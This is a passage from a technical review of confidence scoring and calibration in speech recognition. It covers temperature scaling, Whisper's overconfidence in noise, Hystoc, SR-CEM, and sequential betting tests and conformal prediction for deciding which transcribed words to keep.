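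### Why the probabilities are too high

Most recognisers learn by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct token. This rewards a network for raising that probability even when it already picks the right token. Going from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, lowers the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) studied networks that classify images and documents, and observed that once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can reduce the penalty further only by becoming more confident. It carries this confidence over to new examples, where it makes more mistakes.

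In speech recognition, *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (2016) reports that such training leads to very peaked distributions, which give little probability to sensible alternatives such as homophones. Encoder-decoders are also usually trained by giving the decoder the correct preceding tokens (teacher forcing), whereas in use it receives its own output. After a mistake, the decoder therefore receives input of a kind that was rare in training. For this reason, *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2020) treats the decoder's calibration after an error as uncertain.

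Softmax confidence can also be too low. Beam search may choose a token that was not the most probable one at its step, as with "heat" after "turn" in the earlier example. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, point out that the second most probable token can never have a probability above 1/2, and the third never above 1/3. A token chosen this way therefore has low softmax confidence even when it is correct.

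### Deleted words get no score

All these scores are assigned to tokens in the output, so a word that the recogniser leaves out has no confidence score. Each word in "Turn heat on" could score 0.99, yet the transcript would have a WER of 25% because "the" is missing. Some deletions matter far more, such as the lost negation in the medical consultation about a circular rash.

Researchers usually remove deletions before they evaluate word confidence, as Laptev and Ginsburg did. Published results therefore describe how well the scores detect substitutions and insertions, but not missing words, so a transcript can look better by these measures than it is.

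Qiu and colleagues, at Google, trained a small network to predict how many words are missing before the first word, between each pair of adjacent words, and after the last. It also predicted whether each word was right and whether the whole utterance was free of errors. On about 14,000 voice searches, its estimates of an utterance's accuracy had a typical error of 0.213, slightly lower than the 0.226 of a network trained only on word confidence.

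One of their examples shows how a deletion can affect a neighbouring word. In a synthetic recording of an address, the recogniser output "absolut" where the reference had "upsal at", which counts as a deletion and a substitution. Confidence in "absolut" was 0.62 with word training alone and 0.24 with the combined training. Another wrong word in the same address still scored 0.92.

### Measuring calibration error

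A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the words with confidence p is correct. A test set contains too few words with exactly the same confidence to check this directly, so researchers sort the words into bins of similar confidence. In each bin, they compare the mean confidence with the share of correct words. With n words in total and n_b words in bin b, the two usual summaries are:

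Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in b − mean confidence in b|

Maximum calibration error (MCE) = the largest |share correct in b − mean confidence in b| in any bin

Take 1,000 words in three bins:

| Confidence | Words | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 900 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Below 0.6 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

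The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.018, or 1.8%, and the MCE is 25%. The many easy words dominate the ECE, while the MCE here depends on only 20 words and could change a lot in another sample. Both also depend on the bin boundaries, so values from different studies are hard to compare.

Neither measure shows whether a score can separate right words from wrong ones. If a recogniser gets 95% of words right and gives every word a score of 0.95, its ECE is zero, but the score is useless for finding errors. A score with a high ECE can still be useful for finding them. For a transducer, Laptev and Ginsburg rescaled the same Tsallis entropy in two ways that put the words in the same order, so both versions detected errors equally well, but the ECE was 2.91% with linear rescaling and 28.95% with the exponential formula. They still preferred the exponential version because its scores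 cover more of the range from 0 to 1, which gives users more useful thresholds to choose from. With an ECE that high, its scores are suitable for ranking words but not as probabilities.

### Temperature scaling

The most common correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that a user who has only the probabilities can get the same result from

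pₖ(T) = pₖ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + p_V^(1/T))

With T = 2, the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. The order of the tokens stays the same, so applying the correction after decoding changes the confidences but not the transcript. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

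To find T, a developer needs some recordings with reference transcripts that the recogniser did not see in training. Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the correct tokens the highest overall probability. Because T is the only number to fit, a small set can be enough, but the recogniser must make some errors on it. Otherwise, the fit pushes T towards zero and every confidence towards 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by keeping T at 1 or above.

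Guo and colleagues found that this simple correction worked about as well as or better than more elaborate ones. For one image classifier, it reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Their calibration and test examples came from the same source, which a developer can't count on for speech from unknown rooms and microphones.

For speech, Oneață and colleagues fitted the temperature on recordings of TED talks and tested it on other talks. When they summed token scores over each word, this correction raised the area under the precision-recall curve for errors from 35.0% to 42.2% for entropy, but only from 40.0% to 40.9% for the highest probability, so entropy became the better score. They did not measure calibration.

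### Whisper's confidence in noise

Using one temperature for all tokens also lowers confidences that were accurate or already too low. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) therefore corrects only the tokens that seem overconfident. It first measures how often Whisper makes errors with high confidence in noise.

They ran the medium-sized English version of Whisper on 400 test sentences, each mixed with noise at 29 signal-to-noise ratios from +10 dB to −18 dB. At −10 dB, the noise has ten times the energy of the speech. The noise had the average spectrum of speech, and its loudness rose and fell as speech does, but it contained no words. They discarded obvious hallucinations (text with no basis in the audio), so their results leave out some of the worst output. They called a token overconfident if it was wrong and had a softmax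 confidence of at least 0.7.

At low SNR, 10–20% of all tokens were wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. Whisper was fairly well calibrated in milder noise. Its WER began to climb steeply below 0 dB, but its calibration held until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB. Between those levels, Whisper makes more errors, but its confidence falls roughly as much as its accuracy. In louder noise, its confidence becomes misleading.

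The correction has two parts, which the researchers trained together on noisy audiobook speech at −18 to −5 dB. A classifier first flags tokens as probably overconfident. Its inputs include the highest probability, its margin over the second-highest, the entropy, the token's identity, and a summary of the first three seconds of audio. A second network then chooses a temperature above 1 for each flagged token, so it can only lower the confidence. The classifier found about 70% of the overconfident tokens, but only about 30% of the tokens it flagged were overconfident.

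These were the results before and after the correction:

| SNR | ECE before | ECE after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 4.1% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB | 3.6% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 3.8% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 11.2% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 24.0% | 13.5% | 22.4% | 10.2% |

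From −18 to −5 dB, the selective correction reduced ECE from 8.6% to 3.6%. Choosing one temperature for each SNR, which requires knowing the SNR, reduced it only to 8.2%. But between −5 and +5 dB the selective correction made calibration worse, doubling the ECE between −5 and 0 dB. This is a serious drawback for a user who doesn't know how noisy a recording is, especially since Whisper needed little correction at those levels, although Huo and colleagues call the worsening mild.

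The correction also did little to help separate right tokens from wrong ones. The equal error rate, where the share of wrong tokens accepted equals the share of right tokens rejected, fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. Almost all of the improvement was in the confidence values themselves.

### Word confidence from the candidate list

Word confidence can also be estimated from the scores of whole candidate transcripts, without combining token scores. *Hystoc* (Beneš, Kocour and Burget, 2024) converts the scores on an n-best list into probabilities that add up to one. It then aligns the candidates into slots, much as ROVER does, and gives each word the total probability of the candidates that contain it in that slot.

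In the earlier beam-search example, "turn heat on" had a probability of 0.324 and "turn the heat on" had 0.248. Scaled to add up to one, these become 0.57 and 0.43:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn heat on (0.57) | turn | (empty) | heat | on |
| Turn the heat on (0.43) | turn | the | heat | on |
| Highest score | turn, 1.00 | (empty), 0.57 | heat, 1.00 | on, 1.00 |

The empty word gets its own score, which Fiscus had to set by hand. This partly solves the problem of deletions, since the table shows that a word may be missing between "turn" and "heat". It works only if another candidate on the list contains the missing word. Similarly, an error that every candidate shares gets a confidence of 1.00.

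Beneš and colleagues tested Hystoc on Spanish television recordings with two similar encoder-based recognisers, a transducer and an older type of system. They grouped the output words by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its share of correct words. Confidence closely matched accuracy for every system except the transducer. Three candidates were too few, but ten gave reasonably reliable scores. Dividing the candidates' scores by a temperature of 3 brought confidence closer to accuracy, and raising the temperature to 10 gave no further improvement.

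Hystoc also improved voting across recognisers. A ROVER vote between the two similar systems, with full confidence in every word, had a WER of 17.4%, worse than the 17.3% of the better system alone. Using Hystoc's confidences lowered the vote's WER to 16.8%. Across all the combinations Beneš and colleagues tried, these confidences lowered WER by between 0.2 and 1 percentage point compared with voting without confidences.

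### Learning confidence from scores and ranks

Hystoc and the entropy scores use fixed formulas, while a confidence module learns from examples which signs point to an error. The module is a small separate network that a developer trains after the recogniser is finished, without changing it. Most earlier modules used internal values of one type of recogniser, so they did not work with others. Jia and Van hamme's SR-CEM (Score-Rank Confidence Estimation Module), from July 2026, uses only what beam search has already computed.

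For each word, the module receives five numbers:

- the sum of the scores of its tokens, where a score is the logarithm of a probability;
- the worst rank that any of its tokens had in the vocabulary when beam search chose it;
- the total score of all the words before it;
- the total score of all the words after it;
- the number of tokens in the word.

The rank helps with tokens that did not have the highest score when beam search chose them, and the surrounding scores indicate how well the recognizer did on the rest of the transcript. The token-level version also receives the four highest scores at that step. One layer of 64 units turns these inputs into a confidence between 0 and 1. The word-level version has only about 400 adjustable parameters and adds less than 0.1 milliseconds of processing time per utterance.

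To make training labels, Jia and Van hamme transcribed recordings that have references and aligned each transcript with its reference. They labelled matching words 1 and substituted or inserted words 0. They left out deletions, so SR-CEM does not flag missing words.

Their main recogniser, which combined CTC with an encoder-decoder, was trained on 360 hours of LibriSpeech and had a WER of 4.6% on the clean test recordings. They trained the module on a separate 100 hours. The results below are for whole words, with softmax confidence averaged over each word's tokens. Separation is the probability that a randomly chosen correct word has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

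| Test speech | ECE, softmax | ECE, SR-CEM | MCE, softmax | MCE, SR-CEM | Separation, softmax | Separation, SR-CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 1.67% | 0.35% | 17.91% | 8.17% | 0.931 | 0.899 |
| Clean audiobooks, transducer | 2.57% | 0.71% | 25.56% | 11.95% | 0.908 | 0.768 |
| Noisy audiobooks | 2.54% | 0.64% | 24.76% | 5.58% | 0.926 | 0.891 |
| Dinner parties | 10.79% | 3.42% | 23.59% | 7.46% | 0.828 | 0.829 |
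| Common Voice, module trained on audiobooks | 23.84% | 18.62% | 47.21% | 32.78% | 0.792 | 0.778 |
| Common Voice, module trained on Common Voice | 23.84% | 2.27% | 47.21% | 12.15% | 0.792 | 0.891 |

For the noisy audiobooks and the dinner parties, they adapted the recogniser and trained the module on speech of the same kind. The unadapted recogniser had a WER of 45.8% on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers.

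SR-CEM was better calibrated than softmax in every row, and its main advantage over other learned modules is a lower maximum calibration error (MCE). On clean audiobooks, three of these modules had an ECE between 0.55% and 0.92%, close to SR-CEM's, but an MCE of 17% to 23%. However, softmax was better at separating right words from wrong ones on clean and noisy audiobooks, and much better with the transducer. Softmax might therefore be the better choice for finding the 50 most doubtful words in a transcript, while SR-CEM's values are safer for finding every word with less than a 90% chance of being right.

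In another experiment, Jia and Van hamme found that expected calibration error (ECE) revealed little about separation. When they removed the word's own score from the inputs, ECE on clean audiobooks stayed at 0.35%, but separation fell from 0.899 to 0.605.

The comparison with softmax also somewhat favours SR-CEM, which was trained on labelled recordings, while the softmax scores were uncorrected. Jia and Van hamme did not test temperature scaling because, they argue, one fixed adjustment doesn't suit a recogniser that is overconfident on some tokens and underconfident on others. That is plausible, but without the test it is unclear how much of the gain requires a trained module.

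The main limit of the method, shown in the Common Voice rows, is that it is less accurate on speech unlike its training data. A module trained on audiobooks was still off by 18.62% on average, and training it on 20,000 Common Voice utterances reduced this to 2.27%. Jia and Van hamme say that the module fails when the mismatch is serious, such as when it is trained on clean speech and used in noise. An adversarial perturbation is likely to be a mismatch too, though neither they nor Huo and colleagues tested one. In a targeted attack, the attacker usually adjusts the audio to raise the probability of the chosen words, so the planted text may well have high confidence.

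### What each method needs

The methods differ in what a user must get from the recogniser, and in whether someone must first collect recordings with references:

| Method | Needed from the recogniser | Recordings with references |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | several transcripts | none |
| Highest probability | probability of each output token | none |
| Entropy | probabilities of all tokens at each step | none, except to choose α |
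| Hystoc | candidate list with a score for each candidate | none, except to choose a temperature |
| Temperature scaling | probabilities of all tokens at each step | a small set to fit one number |
| Selective temperature scaling | logits of all tokens, and the audio | a large set of noisy speech |
| SR-CEM | scores and ranks from beam search | thousands of utterances similar to those in use |

Some transcription services return only text. Their users have neither probabilities nor candidate scores, which leaves them with vote shares.

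## Testing which words to keep and which to exclude

A vote share does not reflect how many copies it is based on. A word in four of five noisy copies and a word in 80 of 100 both have a share of 80%, but the first result could easily be luck. A statistical test takes the number of copies into account. It can lead us to keep the word, exclude it, or leave it undecided.

### What the test is about

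Suppose a defender has a recording and has fixed the recogniser, its settings and the noise level σ. The defender makes perturbed copies of the recording, adding fresh noise to each. Let p be the probability that a copy's transcript has a certain word in a certain slot. The defender tests the hypothesis that p ≤ 1/2, meaning that the word appears in that slot in at most half of the transcripts of all the copies they could make.

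This p is the probability that the recogniser outputs the word when noise is added, not the probability that the speaker said it. A consistent misspelling of a surname can have a p close to 1, while a softly spoken word that the recogniser gets right without added noise may have a p of 0.3. Rejecting the hypothesis shows only that the recogniser outputs the word more than half the time at this noise level.

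Olivier and Raj's noisy copies shared many errors, but this does not invalidate a test of this kind. The errors are shared because p is low for some words and high for others. For one word in one recording, the copies differ only in noise that the defender draws independently, so its appearances in the transcripts are also independent, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias.

### A fixed number of copies

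The simplest test is binomial. The defender chooses the number of copies n in advance and counts the appearances X. If p is exactly 1/2,

P(X ≥ k) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. A smaller p makes this probability smaller, so the calculation covers every p up to 1/2. With 16 copies, the probability of 12 or more appearances is 3.8%, and that of 11 or more is 10.5%. A test with a 5% error rate therefore keeps the word if it appears in at least 12 of the 16. With five copies, it has to appear in all five, which has a probability of 3.1%.

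The 5% limit holds only if the defender's decision to stop doesn't depend on the results, as it would if they stopped early on an easy word or added copies for a close one. If the defender runs the binomial test after every copy from the fifth to the sixteenth and stops at the first significant result, a word with p = 1/2 passes 8.8% of the time, although no single test has an error rate above 5%. With no limit on the number of copies, the word would be certain to pass eventually.

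*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes how to test at every step up to a final sample size by tracking what the final test will decide. In the simplest case, the defender can stop at a word's twelfth appearance or fifth miss, because the remaining copies can't change the result. This saves copies on clear words, but the defender can't continue past 16 copies on unclear words.

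### Betting against the hypothesis

A sequential test lets the defender stop or continue at any time. The version here follows *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020), which tests claims about an average by betting against them. Its formula applies to any numbers between 0 and 1. Using it on words in noisy copies, with the stakes and thresholds below, is an illustration, not any paper's exact procedure.

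An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every copy that the word will appear. Let Xᵢ be 1 if it appears in copy i and 0 if it doesn't. After t copies, the wealth is

W_t = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(X_t − m))

Here m is the average under test, in this case 1/2, and λᵢ sets the stake. With λ = 1, the wealth is multiplied by 1.5 when the word appears and by 0.5 when it does not. The expected factor for one copy is

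1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p

If p is 1/2, this equals 1, so the game is fair. If p is lower, the bettor loses on average. A large gain is therefore evidence that p is above 1/2. *Betting on Bets* (2026) calls such a wealth process a test supermartingale. It starts at 1, never becomes negative, and is not expected to grow under any probability that the hypothesis allows.

How large a gain is enough follows from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). The argument has three steps:

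1. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, it can reach 20 with a probability of at most 1/20, since otherwise those cases alone would raise the average above 1. This is Markov's inequality.
2. Suppose the bettor stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and keeps the money. The game is still fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth after any number of copies is still at most 1.
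3. The wealth at copy t is then at least 20 whenever it reached 20 at any earlier copy. By step 1, the probability of having reached 20 by copy t is at most 5%, however large t is.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates the case α = 1/2 with gambling, where the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most 50%. The defender can check the wealth after every copy and, as soon as it reaches 20, reject the hypothesis.

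Eight appearances in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6, whereas seven give only 17.1. With one miss, the word needs ten appearances, which give 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5 = 28.8. The order of the appearances and misses does not affect the wealth. The last column shows how many appearances the binomial test would require if the defender had fixed that number of copies in advance:

| Misses | Appearances needed | Copies used | Wealth | Binomial test, same number of copies |
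|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 25.6 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 28.8 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 | 21.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | 16 | 24.3 | 12 |
| 4 | 15 | 19 | 27.4 | 14 |

In each row, being free to stop at any time costs one extra appearance.

### Choosing the stake

A stake of λ = 1 risks half the wealth on every copy. With the largest stake, λ = 2, the wealth would double with each appearance and reach 32 after five, but a single miss would reduce it to zero permanently. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping the stake at a half or three quarters of the maximum. They also let the bettor change λ between copies, as long as each stake depends only on earlier results. A bettor who could see the next result before choosing the stake would always win, so the wealth would no longer be evidence of anything.

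With λ = 1, a word that appears in every copy passes after eight copies. A word with p = 0.9 passes within 16 copies about 94% of the time, but one with p = 0.75 does so only about 45% of the time. For p between 0.5 and about 0.63, the wealth tends to shrink even though the hypothesis is false, because a miss shrinks it by a larger factor than an appearance grows it. The test can detect such words with a smaller stake, but it needs many more copies. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, a word with p = 0.6 would typically need about 150.

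The threshold of 20 is also stricter than necessary if the defender fixes a maximum number of copies. A word with p = 1/2 reaches 20 within 16 copies only 1.8% of the time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold when there is a fixed maximum. With a maximum of 16 copies, a threshold of 10 would keep the error rate at 4.7%, and six appearances in a row would be enough to reach it. The defender could still stop early, but would have to stop at 16 copies.

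The same method can give a range for p. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas run one game for every possible m, not only m = 1/2, and keep the values whose game has not reached the threshold. If the stake in each game is half the maximum and a word appears in all 16 of 16 copies, we can conclude with 95% confidence that p is above 0.71. A word can therefore appear in every copy and still be quite unstable.

### Excluding a word, or leaving it undecided

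To exclude a word, the defender reverses the bets and tests the hypothesis p ≥ 1/2. The wealth is now multiplied by 1.5 when the word is missing and by 0.5 when it appears. Eight misses in a row bring it to 25.6, and the defender concludes that the word appears in fewer than half of the possible copies.

Running both games at once gives three possible outcomes. The defender keeps the word if the first wealth reaches 20, excludes it if the second does, and otherwise leaves it undecided. These are invented results for the command "turn the heat on", with "beat" as a competitor for "heat":

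| Word | Appearances | Wealth for keeping | Wealth for excluding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn | 8 of 8 | 25.6 | 0.004 | keep |
| heat | 10 of 11 | 28.8 | 0.001 | keep |
| the | 9 of 16 | 0.30 | 0.03 | undecided |
| beat | 0 of 8 | 0.004 | 25.6 | exclude |

A vote would have put "the" in the transcript with 9 votes out of 16. The test leaves the word undecided, and the defender can make more copies, mark the word as doubtful or ask a person to listen. A word can be undecided even when p is far from 1/2, if there are too few copies. For example, a word that appears in all five of five copies has a wealth of 7.6 and is still undecided.

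For any p other than 1/2, only one of the two decisions can be wrong, so the error rate stays at 5%. At exactly 1/2, both would be wrong, and the limit on the error rate rises to 10%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid this by dividing the starting wealth between the two games. With half in each, the wealth in either game has to grow 40-fold to reach 20, which takes ten appearances or ten misses in a row.

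### Correcting for many words

A transcript of 20 words needs 20 tests. If each test had an error rate of exactly 5% and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one wrong decision would be about 64%. The simplest correction uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the total at or below 5%, each test is allowed an error rate of 5% / 20 = 0.25%, and its threshold becomes 1 / 0.0025 = 400.

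A word then needs 15 appearances in a row, since 1.5¹⁴ = 292 is too small and 1.5¹⁵ = 438 is large enough. With one miss it needs 17. All the words can share the same copies, because the union bound doesn't require independent tests. A fairly stable word with p = 0.95 has only a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 copies, so a defender with 15 copies would leave many such words undecided.

With this correction, the binomial test is less strict than the betting test. If the defender commits to 16 copies, 14 appearances are enough for an error rate of 0.21% per word, whereas the betting test allows no misses in 16. A defender who always makes the same number of copies should therefore use the binomial test. The betting test makes sense for a defender who wants to stop early on easy recordings and continue on difficult ones.

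### Picking words on one batch and testing them on another

The correction assumes that the defender lists the words before seeing the copies used to test them. In practice, the candidate words come from those same copies. Suppose a transcript has 20 slots, the word of interest in each has p = 1/2, and the slots vary independently. After five copies, there is a 47% chance that at least one of these words appears in all five. If the defender picks that word and runs the binomial test on the same five copies, the word passes, even though no word in the transcript has p above 1/2. In five fresh copies, it would pass only 3.1% of the time.

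So the defender should use one batch to choose the words, then start again on a second batch with a wealth of 1. The correction then has to cover only the chosen words. If the first batch leaves three words in doubt, the threshold for each is 3 / 0.05 = 60, which a word reaches after 11 appearances in a row instead of 15. Correcting for every word the recogniser might have output would also be valid, but a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words would require far more copies.

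Alignment can also invalidate a test. ROVER merges transcripts one at a time, so where it places a word from the ninth copy can depend on the first eight. If it shifts words to agree with the majority, each appearance of a word makes later ones more likely, and a word with p = 1/2 can gain wealth from the alignment alone. To prevent this, the defender can fix one transcript from the first batch as the pivot and align every test copy to it separately, so that whether the word appears in a copy depends only on that copy's noise.

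The program needs a rule for ties when a word is repeated. Suppose the pivot is "no no turn it off" and a copy has "no turn it off". The single "no" can match either of the first two slots with the same number of edits. The test is valid if the program always chooses the first slot, but not if it chooses whichever slot has more votes so far. Always choosing the first slot may still lead the program to exclude the second "no" because of the rule rather than the sound.

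### Conformal prediction

The tests so far need no labelled speech, but they don't show whether a transcript is correct. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the 1990s, addresses correctness by using recordings with reference transcripts to set a threshold, then keeping every candidate transcript that passes it.

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the standard method. The user chooses a score that is higher when a text fits the recogniser's output less well, such as its negative log probability per character, then scores the reference transcript of each of n calibration recordings. For an error rate α, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in ascending order. With 99 recordings and α = 10%, this is the 90th lowest score. For a new recording, the conformal set contains every text that scores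 no higher than the threshold.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct transcript with a probability of at least 1 − α. This guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the recordings are reordered. If the new recording is exchangeable with the other 99, its correct transcript is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, ignoring ties, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 lowest. The guarantee holds even if the recogniser is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor recogniser needs larger sets.

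Conformal prediction is also a form of exclusion test, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes how it and several extensions fit into a common testing framework. The hypothesis for each candidate is that it is the correct transcript. The p-value is the share of scores, counting the candidate's own, that are at least as high as the candidate's. If only three of the 99 calibration scores are that high, the p-value is (3 + 1) / 100 = 0.04, and the user excludes the candidate at α = 10%.

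The 90% is an average over recordings. A user might get 98% coverage on clear speech and 60% on telephone calls with the same threshold.

### Conformal sets for speech recognition

With speech, the user can't score every possible text and has to rely on a list of candidates, which may not include the correct transcript. In *Applying the conformal prediction paradigm for the uncertainty quantification*, Ernez, Arnold and colleagues (2023) tested conformal prediction with wav2vec 2.0. They wanted a recogniser that could help pilots keep track of radio messages from air traffic control, but ran their tests on 2,620 clean audiobook recordings. Their wider beam search returned an average of 312 candidates per recording, and the list included the exact reference transcript for 84% of recordings, so no method that chooses from those lists could guarantee to include it 90% of the time.

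They therefore used conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the chance of missing the correct answer. The loss was 1 if every transcript in the set had a WER of 2% or more, and 0 otherwise. They turned the candidates' scores into probabilities that added up to one, and added transcripts from the top of the list until their total probability reached λ. (This λ is a cut-off and has nothing to do with the stake in the betting test.) As λ rises, the set grows and the loss can only fall. *CARE* (2026), on medical summaries, gives the general rule for a loss between 0 and 1: choose the smallest λ for which

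(sum of the calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 recordings and α = 20%, the rule allows 19 failures. Ernez and colleagues also made it somewhat stricter to guard against an unlucky choice of calibration recordings.

At a confidence of 80%, the sets met the target in 82.4% to 82.8% of test recordings and contained 29 to 44 transcripts on average. The paper's abstract states that the WER is below 2%, but the method guarantees only that at least one transcript in the set has a WER that low. The recordings average about 20 words, and a single error in a text of up to 50 words gives a WER of 2% or more. For most recordings, the method therefore guarantees that at least one of about 30 transcripts is exact. The sets contain the exact transcript more often than the top candidate alone, which was exact in about 61% of recordings, but someone still has to pick it out of the set.

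Long lists of candidate transcripts are hard for people to use, so Ernez and colleagues also applied conformal prediction to the words of the top transcript. They trained a classifier to judge whether each word was correct, mainly from the share of candidates that contained it and the same shares for its neighbours. The conformal set for a word could contain "correct", "wrong" or both, and they treated words with both labels as uncertain.

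At 90% confidence, about 10% of words were uncertain, and the set contained the right label for 91% of words. However, only about 5.5% of the words were wrong, so the method could reach 90% overall while doing badly on them. For the wrong words, the set included "wrong" only 51% to 54% of the time, so nearly half of the errors passed as correct. Calibrating separately on right and wrong words raised this to at least 90%, but made 55% to 68% of all words uncertain. A reviewer would have to check more than half the transcript to get the coverage claimed in the abstract for badly transcribed words.

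An earlier experiment, in *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction* (2021), used conformal sets to fill gaps in the transcript of a 2009 TED talk by Michelle Obama, where a recogniser had marked some words as unknown. A language model proposed a set of words for each gap at 75% confidence. It used the surrounding text, not the audio, so the sets could include words that fit the sentence but sound nothing like what she said.

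In *Confident and Adaptive Generative Speech Recognition via Risk Control*, Damri and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026) used the recogniser's confidence scores to decide how many candidate transcripts to give to a language model, which then produces a corrected transcript. They report matching or exceeding the accuracy of methods that use a fixed number of candidates, while using fewer on average. Their guarantee limits how much worse the WER is than the best achievable with the same model and candidates. It can hold even when the transcript is poor, because if all the candidates are bad, the best achievable result is bad too.

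Learn then Test treats each possible setting as a hypothesis that the risk is too high, and allows only settings for which a test rejects that hypothesis. The guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of calibration data, while the rule in *CARE* limits only the average risk. Testing many settings requires a correction for multiple tests, just as testing many words does. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which removes unsupported claims from the output of vision-language models, testing each threshold separately at a 10% risk gives a limit of 17% for all the thresholds together.

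### When the new recording differs from the calibration set

A change in noise can break exchangeability. Suppose a user calibrates on speech in mild noise and then receives a much noisier recording. The recogniser may assign the correct transcript a much lower probability than it assigned to the correct transcript of any calibration recording, so the new transcript's score falls outside the threshold. Measurements of Whisper by Huo and colleagues suggest how much noise can matter. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would have let through more than four times as many wrong tokens in their loudest noise as in mild noise.

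An attack is worse, since the attacker chooses the recording to mislead the recogniser. The correct transcript's score no longer has a random rank among the calibration scores, and the attacker can try to push it as high as possible while keeping the planted text's score low. Coverage can then fall far below 90%, even to zero. Calibrating on attacked recordings restores the guarantee only for attacks from the same source. The user would not notice the failure, because measuring coverage requires reference transcripts. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) studies the related problem of when to accept a language model's answers. It tunes its acceptance thresholds on separate labelled data, but does not claim conformal validity when the data change.

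The betting test does not have this weakness, because its only randomness is the noise that the defender adds. An attacker can change p by changing the recording, but cannot make a word with p ≤ 1/2 pass more than 5% of the time without predicting the noise. But if the attacker raises p for a planted word above 1/2, the test will correctly keep the word, because it is then the recogniser's majority output.

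Conformal prediction supports the stronger conclusion, but only if users can label speech from the setting where they will apply the method. The pilots that Ernez and colleagues had in mind would need reference transcripts of cockpit radio, which has its own noise, accents and vocabulary. They would also need a new calibration whenever a change in equipment noticeably altered the sound.

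## Ranking the remaining transcripts

Testing individual words can leave several whole transcripts as candidates, and most users need just one. Voting on each word position separately can produce a sentence that mixes words from different candidates. Choosing a whole transcript avoids this, but different rules can pick different transcripts from the same list.

### The most probable and the most frequent transcript

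Suppose three candidates for a voice command remain:

| Candidate | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | turn that beat down | 0.40 |
| B | turn the heat on | 0.35 |
| C | turn the heater on | 0.25 |

The probabilities may be the recogniser's own scores, scaled to add up to one, or the share of perturbed copies that produced each text. A is three word edits away from both B and C, while B and C differ by one word.

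The simplest rule is to take the candidate with the highest model score, here A. If the probabilities are accurate, this gives the best chance of getting the whole sentence right. The probabilities are often inaccurate, as Huo and colleagues found for Whisper in loud noise. *Don't Be so Sure! Boosting ASR Decoding via Confidence Relaxation* reports that recognisers first trained on speech without transcripts (self-supervised learning) tend to be exceptionally confident. This makes beam search less effective, because nearly all the probability goes to one or very few tokens.

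A second rule is to transcribe many perturbed copies of the audio and choose the most frequent transcript. This requires no scores. It can disagree with the first rule, for example when the recogniser gives its highest score to a transcript that it rarely outputs once the defender adds faint noise.

Exact repeats become rare as transcripts get longer. If each word in a copy independently has a 0.9 probability of matching the usual output, a four-word command comes out unchanged 66% of the time and a 20-word sentence only 12% of the time. This is why a vote on whole sentences did not work for Olivier and Raj. Even for short commands, a narrow lead means little, as when 20 copies give A eight times, B seven times and C five times.

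### Minimum Bayes risk

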